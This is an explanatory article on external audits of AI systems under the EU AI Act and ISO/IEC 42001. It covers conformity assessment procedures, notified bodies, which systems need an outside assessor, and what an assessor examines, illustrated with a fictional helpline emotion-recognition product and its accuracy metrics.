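# Third-party audits of AI systems under the EU AI Act and ISO standards

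## What an external audit of an AI system is

In an external audit of an AI system, people from outside the organisation that built the system check it, or the organisation itself, against written requirements and report the result. In Europe, such audits take two main forms. The first falls under product law. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires an assessment of certain AI systems before anyone sells or uses them, and an outside body must assess some of these systems. The second is voluntary. A company hires an auditor to certify that how it manages AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023.

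Both forms of audit grew out of older practice. Outside bodies have long assessed lifts, pressure vessels and medical devices, and audited companies' procedures for quality and information security. The AI rules reuse most of that work's vocabulary and institutions.

### Conformity assessment and its three parties

The general name for this work is conformity assessment: the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, take the legal definition from Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, which counts testing, calibration, inspection and certification among an assessor's activities. (All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises assessors, so they know the system from the inside and have a stake in it.)

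A test measures a property, such as the error rate of a face-matching program on a fixed set of photographs. An inspection adds an expert's judgement. In certification, an outside body states in writing that the requirements are met, usually after a test or an audit. In standards, an audit strictly means comparing records, interviews and observed practice with stated criteria, but writers on AI often use the word for all of these activities. The result of any of them holds only for the requirements assessed, so a program that passes a cybersecurity assessment may still be inaccurate or biased.

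Standards bodies sort assessments by who carries them out:

- In a first-party assessment, the organisation assesses itself. A software company tests its own CV-sorting program for bias against women and then signs a declaration that the program meets the law.
- In a second-party assessment, a customer does the work. A bank that plans to buy a credit-scoring model sends its own risk specialists to the vendor, and they go through the training data and test results before the bank signs the contract.
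- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both the organisation and its customers. A specialised body examines a system for identifying people at a distance by their faces before the vendor may sell it.

An audit by a customer is also external, but it serves that customer, and the findings usually stay between the two firms. The AI Act's conformity assessment procedures do not include customer audits. Either the provider (the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) assesses its own system, or an independent body takes part. The organisation under assessment normally chooses and pays the independent body, and Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies with contracts of this kind.

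### Product, management system or claim

Audits also differ in what they examine. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. A product auditor examines how one version of the software performs on test data, what its design file contains, and whether a recruiter can overrule it. A management system auditor examines whether the company has a procedure for testing new versions, whether somebody has the authority to stop a release, and whether the records show that staff followed the procedure last time. In a third kind of engagement, the auditor checks a public claim, such as that the software "treats men and women equally", against the evidence the company holds.

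An audit of a management system usually looks at a sample of the company's projects, so a certificate for the system is at best indirect evidence about any one product. A well-run company can still release a faulty one. A product assessment covers the version that the assessor saw and provides little evidence about the next update. It also doesn't establish that the company is well run, since a sound product can come from a company that largely fails to follow its written procedures. EU law therefore often combines the two. It calls the company's system a quality management system, which under the AI Act means the documented policies and procedures by which a provider ensures that its AI systems comply with the Act.

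### The chain of trust

A buyer who sees a certificate rarely knows anything about the firm that issued it, so a chain of institutions exists to make up for this. The chain starts with a law or a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes many of the standards, some of them jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. ISO does not carry out audits or issue certificates, so "ISO-certified" means that another body has issued a certificate against an ISO standard.

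An accreditation body confirms that the assessor, the outside body that performs the audit, is competent for a specific kind of work. Accreditation to audit information security, for example, does not cover AI. Under Regulation 765/2008, each EU member state that accredits assessors does so through a single non-profit national body, which gets its authority from the government, the final level of oversight.

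Accreditation bodies judge assessors against standards as well. Jacobs and colleagues list the four that matter most for AI:

- ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that audit and certify management systems
- ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories
- ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, services and processes

The rules for assessors therefore also distinguish between products and management systems. An organisation can be competent to audit a company's procedures without being authorised to certify its products.

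For assessments that EU product law requires, a national notifying authority must also designate the assessor and report it to the European Commission. The assessor then becomes a notified body. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its technical competence, but its legal power comes from the designation. Certification to ISO standards requires no designation. Accreditation is the main safeguard there, but it is optional, so firms without it can also sell certificates.

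The bodies that oversee an assessor do not repeat its assessments. An accreditation body reviews the assessor's staff and methods and watches some of its work. This gives grounds for confidence in the assessor's general competence, but it is not a second opinion on a particular AI system.

### Voluntary certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. Any organisation can apply the standard without an external audit. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body to audit it against the standard. The AI Act does not require such a certificate, though a customer may demand one in a contract. The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, not the AI systems that the organisation builds or uses.

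### The EU's product-safety framework

The AI Act's assessments start with the product. The Act is one of several EU laws based on a 2008 template, the New Legislative Framework. According to *Unboxing the EU Product Act* (2026), a presentation by ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards, 30 legal acts are in line with the framework. It has two main parts. Regulation 765/2008 sets the rules for accreditation and the general principles of CE marking. Decision No 768/2008/EC gives legislators common definitions, standard duties for manufacturers and importers, and a set of assessment procedures to choose from. A separate 2019 regulation covers most market surveillance, the checks that public authorities make on products already on sale.

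At the end of the process, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it meets the applicable EU rules. No authority awards the mark, and for many products the manufacturer does all the checking itself, so the mark alone does not show that a product had an outside audit. High-risk AI systems will also carry the mark, in digital form if the system is supplied digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number will follow the mark.

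Decision 768/2008 sets out eight procedures, called Modules A to H, some of which have variants. They differ in how much an outside body does and what it examines. Under Module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production. Under Module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product, and under Module C the manufacturer then ensures that production matches the approved type. Under Module H, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing, and keeps it under surveillance. The variant H1 adds an examination of the design. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the AI Act's procedure for outside assessment, in Annex VII, largely mirrors H1, so the notified body examines both the company and the product.

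The common template allowed the legislators to avoid assessing the same product twice, an aim the Commission had announced in a 2020 white paper. A manufacturer of a surgical robot with an AI safety component follows the procedure in the EU's medical device law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. But when Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures across the product laws, they found that several, including Modules B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of the quality management system, which is central to the AI Act's own procedures. Their analysis describes the Act before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. The amended article on conformity assessment expressly adds an assessment of the quality management system to the product-law procedure, which addresses at least that part of the criticism.

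The 2008 framework is due for revision. The European Parliament (2026) describes a plan to combine the 2008 rules, market surveillance and standardisation in a single European Product Act. On 5 October 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, described the reform as still to come.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It can also be high-risk because it is a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The European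 Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the system, and repeat this throughout the system's life |
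| 10 | Data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Before sale, write a file on the system's design, data, testing and risks, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Supply instructions that allow users to interpret the output and know its limits |
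| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, disregard its output and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it, including against deliberate attacks |

According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the risks behind this list are bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Ordinary product law does not cover most of these. The Act's articles are general, though. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure that a provider or assessor could use as a pass mark. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of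 conformity, which means the law assumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

The 2026 amendment kept the seven headings but reduced some of the work under them. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger firms, may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act requirement can be limited.

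### When the duties start

Under the 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, which older guides still list.

The amendment moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

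Systems already on the market get more time to comply, in some cases without limit. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without an assessment until the design changes significantly. For a CV-sorting program first sold in November 2027, the length of the exemption will therefore depend on which software updates count as significant changes. Providers and users of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

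The legislators' two main reasons for the delay were that the standards were late and that the national authorities were too. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, describes how the standards fell behind. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards organisations missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a regulation on standardisation that same month, which the Commission estimates would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Parliament and Council have yet to examine the proposal,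 and the dates in the AI Act do not depend on it. The duties begin in December 2027 whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

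## Which AI systems need an outside assessor under the AI Act

Most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk need no outside assessor. The provider checks its own system, signs a declaration and may then sell it. An outside body is mainly involved when a system analyses biometric data and its provider has not fully applied harmonised standards, or when the AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs a notified body under the law covering that product.

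Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 43 sets the procedure for assessing them. The table shows the outcome for five systems.

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Program that screens CVs | Recruitment (Annex III) | The provider |
| Program that infers customers' emotions from their voices | Biometrics (Annex III) | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards |
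| Software that finds signs of disease in medical scans | Medical device that needs a notified body | The notified body for the device |
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Safety component of machinery | A notified body if the system has "self-evolving" behaviour; otherwise possibly the manufacturer |
| Exam-scoring tool built on the company's own general-purpose model | Education (Annex III) | The provider |

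### Listed uses and the exemption from the list

For the uses in Annex III, classification depends on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The list includes CV screening, under recruitment, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification is the same if the program only advises and a recruiter makes every decision, because a human in the loop does not change what the system is for. The draft also treats separate modules as one system if their joint output influences the decision on an applicant, so a vendor cannot avoid the classification by splitting up its program. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, before the 2026 amendment, and it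 is not binding.

There is one way off the list. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
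- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs into a uniform format might be exempt from the high-risk category. One that ranks applicants will not be, because a system that profiles people (evaluates them automatically from their personal data) is always high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows no change to the conditions for exemption.

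The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the record. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exemptions. Still, nobody outside the company has to confirm the decision before the system goes on sale, so a wrong classification may go unnoticed unless an authority investigates.

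### Internal control for most listed uses

For high-risk systems in the seven areas of Annex III other than biometrics, Article 43(2) requires internal control. Under this procedure (Annex VI), the provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the technical documentation shows compliance with Articles 9 to 15, and that design and monitoring match the documentation. The provider of the CV screener does all of this itself. It can hire an outside auditor, but this has no legal effect on the procedure.

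Jacobs and colleagues also point out that Annex VI requires the provider to check its quality management system once, while in an outside assessment a notified body must keep that system under surveillance after approving it.

According to its preamble, the AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment because professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and AI systems for recruitment or education pose different kinds of risk. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend it to the other areas of Annex III without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

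### Biometric systems

Biometrics is the exception. Annex III lists three biometric uses: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive or protected characteristics, and recognising emotions. *Biometrics*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk, gives software that finds selected people in media archives by face or voice as an example of the first. A system that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, such as the face lock on a phone, is not on the list.

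Software that analyses calls to a telephone helpline and flags customers who sound angry is an emotion recognition system, because it infers emotions from voices, which are biometric data. A program that searches typed messages for angry words would not be one.

The vendor also has to avoid prohibited uses, which no conformity assessment can make lawful. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes Article 5(1)(f), which prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to call centres that track their employees' emotions by voice. A helpline records both sides of a conversation, so the vendor needs to confine the analysis to the customer.

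For the lawful use, the procedure depends on standards:

- **With harmonised standards.** If the vendor has applied standards that cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, it may choose between internal control and the procedure in Annex VII, in which a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing, have the same effect.
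- **Without them.** If the standards do not exist, or the vendor has applied only some of them, it must use Annex VII. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

The same software may or may not need an outside assessor, depending on how the provider shows that it complies. Until the set of standards is complete or common specifications exist, every provider of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body. Once the set is complete, a provider that follows it can sell such a system without any outside check. Protection will then depend largely on what the standards require and how honestly providers apply them.

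### Police, immigration and asylum authorities

A provider that uses Annex VII can normally choose its notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, a market surveillance authority (the public authority that checks products already on sale) acts as the notified body under Article 43(1). Under Article 74, this will often be the national data protection authority. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

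This rule only changes who carries out an Annex VII assessment. Software that helps police judge the reliability of evidence falls under the law enforcement heading of Annex III, so its provider uses internal control and no authority assesses it before sale. The provider of a police face recognition system can also avoid an outside assessment by fully applying harmonised standards and choosing internal control.

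### AI in regulated products

Different rules apply to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, which has two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, which now contains eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices. For products under Section B, which include vehicles, trains and aircraft, the requirements take effect only when the EU writes them into the product laws.

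AI in either section is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party assessment. The European Union's 2026 amendment narrowed both conditions. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that serves only comfort, efficiency, automation or similar purposes is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)).

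The European Commission's draft guidelines use a household gas boiler to illustrate how the two provisions work together. An AI system that optimises the boiler's combustion is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. An AI system that only learns when the residents want the heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would lead to a cold house or a higher bill.

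Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the second condition if it needs an outside assessor only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This probably removes much of the radio equipment sector from the high-risk category, because the radio equipment directive lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves. They need a notified body mainly for matters such as use of the radio spectrum, when they have not followed harmonised standards.

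Software that finds signs of disease in medical scans is itself a medical device. Under the software rule in the medical device regulation, a program that supplies information for diagnosis belongs at least to class IIa, and manufacturers of ordinary devices in that class or above need a notified body. The software is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, and its manufacturer follows the medical device procedure. If a device also has a use listed in Annex III, such as recognising a patient's emotions, its manufacturer still follows that procedure under the amended Article 43(3).

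### What the mapping of product laws found

In July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues published the first full overview of which products this route covers. They listed 31 assessment procedures or parts of procedures from the AI Act and the laws in Section A, which then still included machinery, and matched them to the product categories in each law in a table. Crosses mark the procedures a manufacturer may use for each category, and small numbers show which procedures are alternatives and which must be combined. An AI safety component is high-risk if every option for its product category involves a notified body, but not if the manufacturer is free to assess the product itself.

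Their main finding is that whether an AI system is high-risk depends on decisions that legislators made in older laws, mostly without AI in mind. For example, the directive on recreational craft assigns assessment procedures partly by a boat's length and the waters it is designed for. The same AI system for avoiding collisions could therefore be high-risk on a large yacht built for the open sea but not on a small boat built for sheltered waters.

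Jacobs and colleagues object that AI can make a product riskier than its class suggests. The AI Act's preamble acknowledges that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, but the classification rule does not account for this. A few product laws do address these risks. The machinery regulation, for example, requires a notified body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. This requirement also makes the components high-risk under the AI Act. Most of the other product laws have no similar rule.

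According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act deliberately builds on the risk classes in product law to avoid burdening low-risk products that contain AI. A separate AI classification would also force manufacturers to use two risk scales for one product. Because the mapping is based on legal texts, it identifies products that could escape the rules but does not show how many dangerous ones do.

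The most serious gap that Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices, which need no third-party assessment under the medical device regulation unless they are class III implants. An AI safety component in an exempt device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so it needs no assessment by a notified body and none of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to it. Their example is custom-made software that informs treatment decisions in which an error could kill the patient. They believe the legislators overlooked this case, and they call for an urgent correction.

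The 2026 amendment did not make one. The gap is narrower than it sounds, though, because a custom-made device must be made for a particular patient on a written prescription. Diagnostic software sold to many hospitals does not qualify, even if the vendor adapts it to each of them. The gap would grow if personalised AI tools became common in medicine, which is the concern raised in the paper.

### Company and system: the new Article 43(3)

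Jacobs and colleagues also asked whether the borrowed procedures examine the right things, and they argue that an assessor has to look at both the company and the system. A one-time test provides little information about a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, so it matters how the company monitors it and responds to problems.

The original Article 43(3) let assessors approve some products without auditing the quality management system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring this audit, but its proposal also deleted the sentence that applied the AI Act's rules on examining the documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would let an assessor approve a company without examining the system where a product law relies on quality assurance alone (Module H).

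The legislators did not adopt that version. Alongside the new audit, the final text of Article 43(3) keeps the provisions on technical documentation, testing and access to the model, and adds continued surveillance of the quality management system. The warning therefore no longer applies to Section A products that go to a notified body, because the assessor must examine both the quality management system and the AI system itself. This duty starts only in August 2028, and it is uncertain how thoroughly assessors will carry it out.

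### When manufacturers may still assess themselves

Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product "is required" to undergo a third-party assessment, and it is unclear whether an assessment the manufacturer can opt out of counts as required.

A literal reading of Article 6(1) suggests that the AI in a toy is not high-risk if the manufacturer opts out of third-party assessment, so the high-risk rules would not apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43(3) sets a rule for manufacturers of high-risk products who opt out, and that rule would be pointless if opting out meant that the product was not high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines reach the same conclusion and cite the preamble to the new toy safety regulation,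 which states it expressly.

The 2026 amendment confirms that an AI safety component can be high-risk even if no notified body assesses the product. The manufacturer keeps its option to self-assess only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A toy maker that follows every toy standard but has no AI standards to apply does not meet this condition.

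The amended paragraph is ambiguous, but the safer reading is that the self-assessment option exists and manufacturers cannot use it until the AI standards or common specifications are available. The paragraph allows self-assessment "only if" the manufacturer has applied standards for the AI requirements too, and the preamble describes a manufacturer who relies on standards for both laws. However, another sentence in the paragraph says that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment "only because" the product contains high-risk AI. A toy maker could rely on that sentence to avoid a notified body while the AI standards are missing.

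### Machinery and the robot

Since machinery is now in Section B, the assessment of a robot's safety component depends on the machinery regulation and not on Article 43(3).

The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a camera system that detects people in a robot's work area and slows or stops the robot. Its purpose is to prevent injury, so it is a safety component. Under the machinery regulation, a notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A camera system that keeps learning in the factory clearly falls under this rule. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is open to dispute whether the rule also covers a system that learned from examples during development and no longer changes after sale. If it does not, the system falls into the same category as other devices for detecting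 people, and the manufacturer can assess it without a notified body if harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements.

The AI requirements that the Commission is to add to the Machinery Regulation must reflect Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

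The European Union's amendment did not change the assessment procedures in the machinery regulation, though, which partly revives the concern about assessing only the company or only the system. According to the table by Jacobs and colleagues, the manufacturer of a self-learning safety component can choose type examination followed by its own production control (Modules B and C), verification of the individual unit (Module G) or full quality assurance (Module H). The first two options do not require an audit of the quality management system, and the third centres on that system. Article 43(3), which now requires an examination of both the company and the system, does not apply to machinery. The result will depend on how the Commission words the new requirements. If they make quality management a requirement for the product itself, a notified body may have to examine the manufacturer's quality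 management under any of the modules.

### Assessments under the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, now also has a role in some assessments before sale. Under the amended Article 75, it alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office is also the only supervisor of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

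If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for it, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

Few systems are likely to need this procedure, because only biometric systems require an outside assessor apart from those covered by product law, and the first group excludes AI in Annex I products. One plausible case is a company that trains its own general-purpose speech model and uses it to build emotion recognition software for helplines. Without full harmonised standards, the company would have to apply to the Commission. A vendor that built the same software on another company's model would go to a notified body instead,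 unless the software was part of a very large platform.

### General-purpose models

Most systems built on a company's own model are treated like the exam-scoring tool. Annex III lists exam scoring, so the tool is high-risk and its provider follows internal control. Because the company also developed the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the tool after sale. But Article 75(1e) applies only if Article 43 requires a third-party assessment, and for education it does not. The company can therefore put the tool on the market without an outside assessment of the tool or the model.

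If another company built the tool on the same model, that company would also use internal control, but a national authority would normally supervise it. The two companies would have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the toolmaker needs to comply with the Act.

A general-purpose AI model never goes to a notified body. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act treats the model and a system built on it as separate legal objects with separate duties, even if one company makes both. Articles 6 and 43 apply to the system. Developers of models must instead document them, inform the companies that build on them, and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents.

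The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, comes closest to an external audit. Developers who sign it commit to having their models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can do without the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The developer selects the evaluators, who need no designation from a public authority and issue no certificate. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, according to the preamble to the European Union's amendment.

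Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do so when the information it requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The power to evaluate models has applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike a conformity assessment, an evaluation is not a condition for releasing a model, and the AI Office decides whether to conduct one.

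## What a notified body examines, step by step

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system and reviews the AI system's technical documentation. If it approves both, it issues a certificate, then audits the provider periodically and decides whether to approve later changes. The European Union's 2026 amendment did not change Annex VII.

In this example, a small fictional company sells a bank the software that flags angry customers on helpline calls. The software alerts the agent who took the call, so that the agent can pass the customer to senior staff. The company needs a notified body as long as the harmonised standards are incomplete. Because the high-risk duties start only on 2 December 2027, the assessor's requests described here are based on the Act's articles rather than on past assessments.

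### The application

The company first applies for an assessment of its quality management system. The application contains:

- a list of all AI systems that the quality management system covers
- the technical documentation for each of them
- the documents of the quality management system, covering every subject in Article 17
- a description of how the company keeps that system adequate and effective
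- a written declaration that the company has not lodged the same application with another notified body

A second application covers the helpline software and includes its technical documentation. It needs the same declaration, which stops a provider from submitting the same file to several notified bodies and choosing the most favourable decision.

### The audit of the quality management system

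Article 17 lists thirteen subjects that the quality management system must cover. They include procedures for designing and testing AI systems, handling data, managing risks, monitoring systems after sale, reporting serious incidents and controlling changes. The company must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each subject.

An auditor could follow the latest release of the helpline software through the records to check which tests the procedure required, who signed the results, and whether the release went ahead after a failed test. Annex VII does not prescribe such methods or set the number of releases to check. It mentions visits to the company's premises only as part of the surveillance that follows approval.

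A provider that has not fully applied harmonised standards must describe how it ensures compliance by other means. These are the providers that have to use Annex VII, so the notified body will often be judging a method that the provider devised itself. The notified body can compare the provider's procedures with the new European standard on quality management, but there is no finished standard for judging the accuracy of the provider's software.

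The auditor also has to consider the company's size. Article 17 requires effort in proportion to it, but a small provider must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires. The EU's amendment also allows all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked firms to use a simplified form of some elements of the quality management system, an option previously reserved for microenterprises. The Commission is to issue guidelines on which elements qualify. Otherwise, the auditor decides how few written procedures a company of twelve people can have.

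At the end, the notified body sends the company its conclusions and a decision with reasons.

### The review of the technical documentation

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The company must describe the software's purpose, design, development, performance and limits, as well as its risks and the changes made over time. It must explain why its performance metrics are suitable, attach dated and signed test reports, and include a plan for monitoring the software after sale. The Commission's template for this plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

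The assessor compares this file with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, starting with the intended purpose. The company states that the software analyses only customers, but the bank could easily use it on its own agents, which would be prohibited. Article 9 requires the company to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the assessor would ask whether the software discards the agent's side of the call and whether the bank could change that in the settings.

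*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often see documentation, especially of data, as time-consuming and optional. As a result, auditors may find few details about how people labelled the data or what went wrong in processing it. The helpline company can't easily reconstruct these records years later, so it would have to start keeping them early in development.

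The table shows what an assessor might request on five subjects.

| Subject | Evidence the assessor could request | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Where the recordings came from, the instructions to the people who labelled them, and how often two labellers agreed | When data are "sufficiently representative" |
| Accuracy across groups | Error rates by sex, age, accent and speech impairment, with the number of calls behind each rate | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable |
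| Logging | The log of a test call, showing the software version, the alert and any fault | Which events to record |
| Human oversight | A trial showing how often agents disregarded false alerts | How well agents must perform |
| Security | Results of attempts to fool the software with altered audio, tamper with its training data or steal the model | How capable an attacker to assume |

For data quality, Article 10 requires the provider to examine its assumptions about what the data measure. A recording does not establish what the speaker felt. If actors recorded the training calls, the software may have learned to detect acted anger. If labellers only heard the calls, their labels record who sounded angry to them, not who was angry. An assessor would want to know whether the company claims to detect actual anger or only speech that sounds angry, and what supports the claim.

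The data must also suit the place and setting of use. Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the intended setting. Software trained and tested on calls to Portuguese banks would benefit from this presumption in a Portuguese bank, but probably not in a Finnish hospital.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance. Two people must also confirm each match these systems make before anyone acts on it. Neither rule covers emotion recognition. The helpline software must log events that help to detect risks and substantial modifications and to monitor its operation. The assessor has to judge whether the company chose the right events.

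Human oversight is difficult on a live call because the agent has seconds to react. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output. A button for dismissing alerts would meet part of this requirement. But if agents in the trial almost never pressed it, even when the alert was plainly wrong, the assessor would have reason to doubt that the oversight works.

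### Accuracy without a pass mark

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which in the Act means how well the system does its job, not a particular statistic. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices someone must make before this requirement can be applied. Each is partly technical and partly a judgement about which errors matter. The paper's main example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but the same choices arise with angry callers.

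The first choice is the metric. Suppose the company tests its software on 10,000 calls, of which 300 come from angry customers. The table compares two possible versions with a program that never raises an alert.

| | No alerts at all | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry customers found | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| False alerts | 0 | 270 | 80 |
| Accuracy (share of all calls judged correctly) | 97.0% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
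| Recall (share of angry customers found) | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Precision (share of alerts that are correct) | – | 40% | 60% |
| F1 score (combines recall and precision) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The useless program has higher plain accuracy than version A. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a similar warning about a melanoma app advertised as 99.8% accurate, since a program that never detects cancer could score about as well in the general population. Plain accuracy also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A developer can give one error more weight than the other, but deciding how much more is a value judgment.

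The second choice is how to balance several metrics. Versions A and B have the same F1 score even though A finds more angry customers and B raises fewer false alerts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, because a combined score hides the developer's priorities from anyone checking the file. Annex IV requires separate figures for relevant groups of people but not for each metric.

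The third is the test data. The sample should resemble the people the bank will use the software on, and the company should state how uncertain the results are. A common method is to keep the proportions of important groups the same in the training and test data. The sample needed grows quickly when several characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and six accents make 48 groups, so the 300 angry customers would average about six per group. One more missed customer would then lower a group's recall by about 17 percentage points. The assessor has to decide whether to accept broader groups or demand more data.

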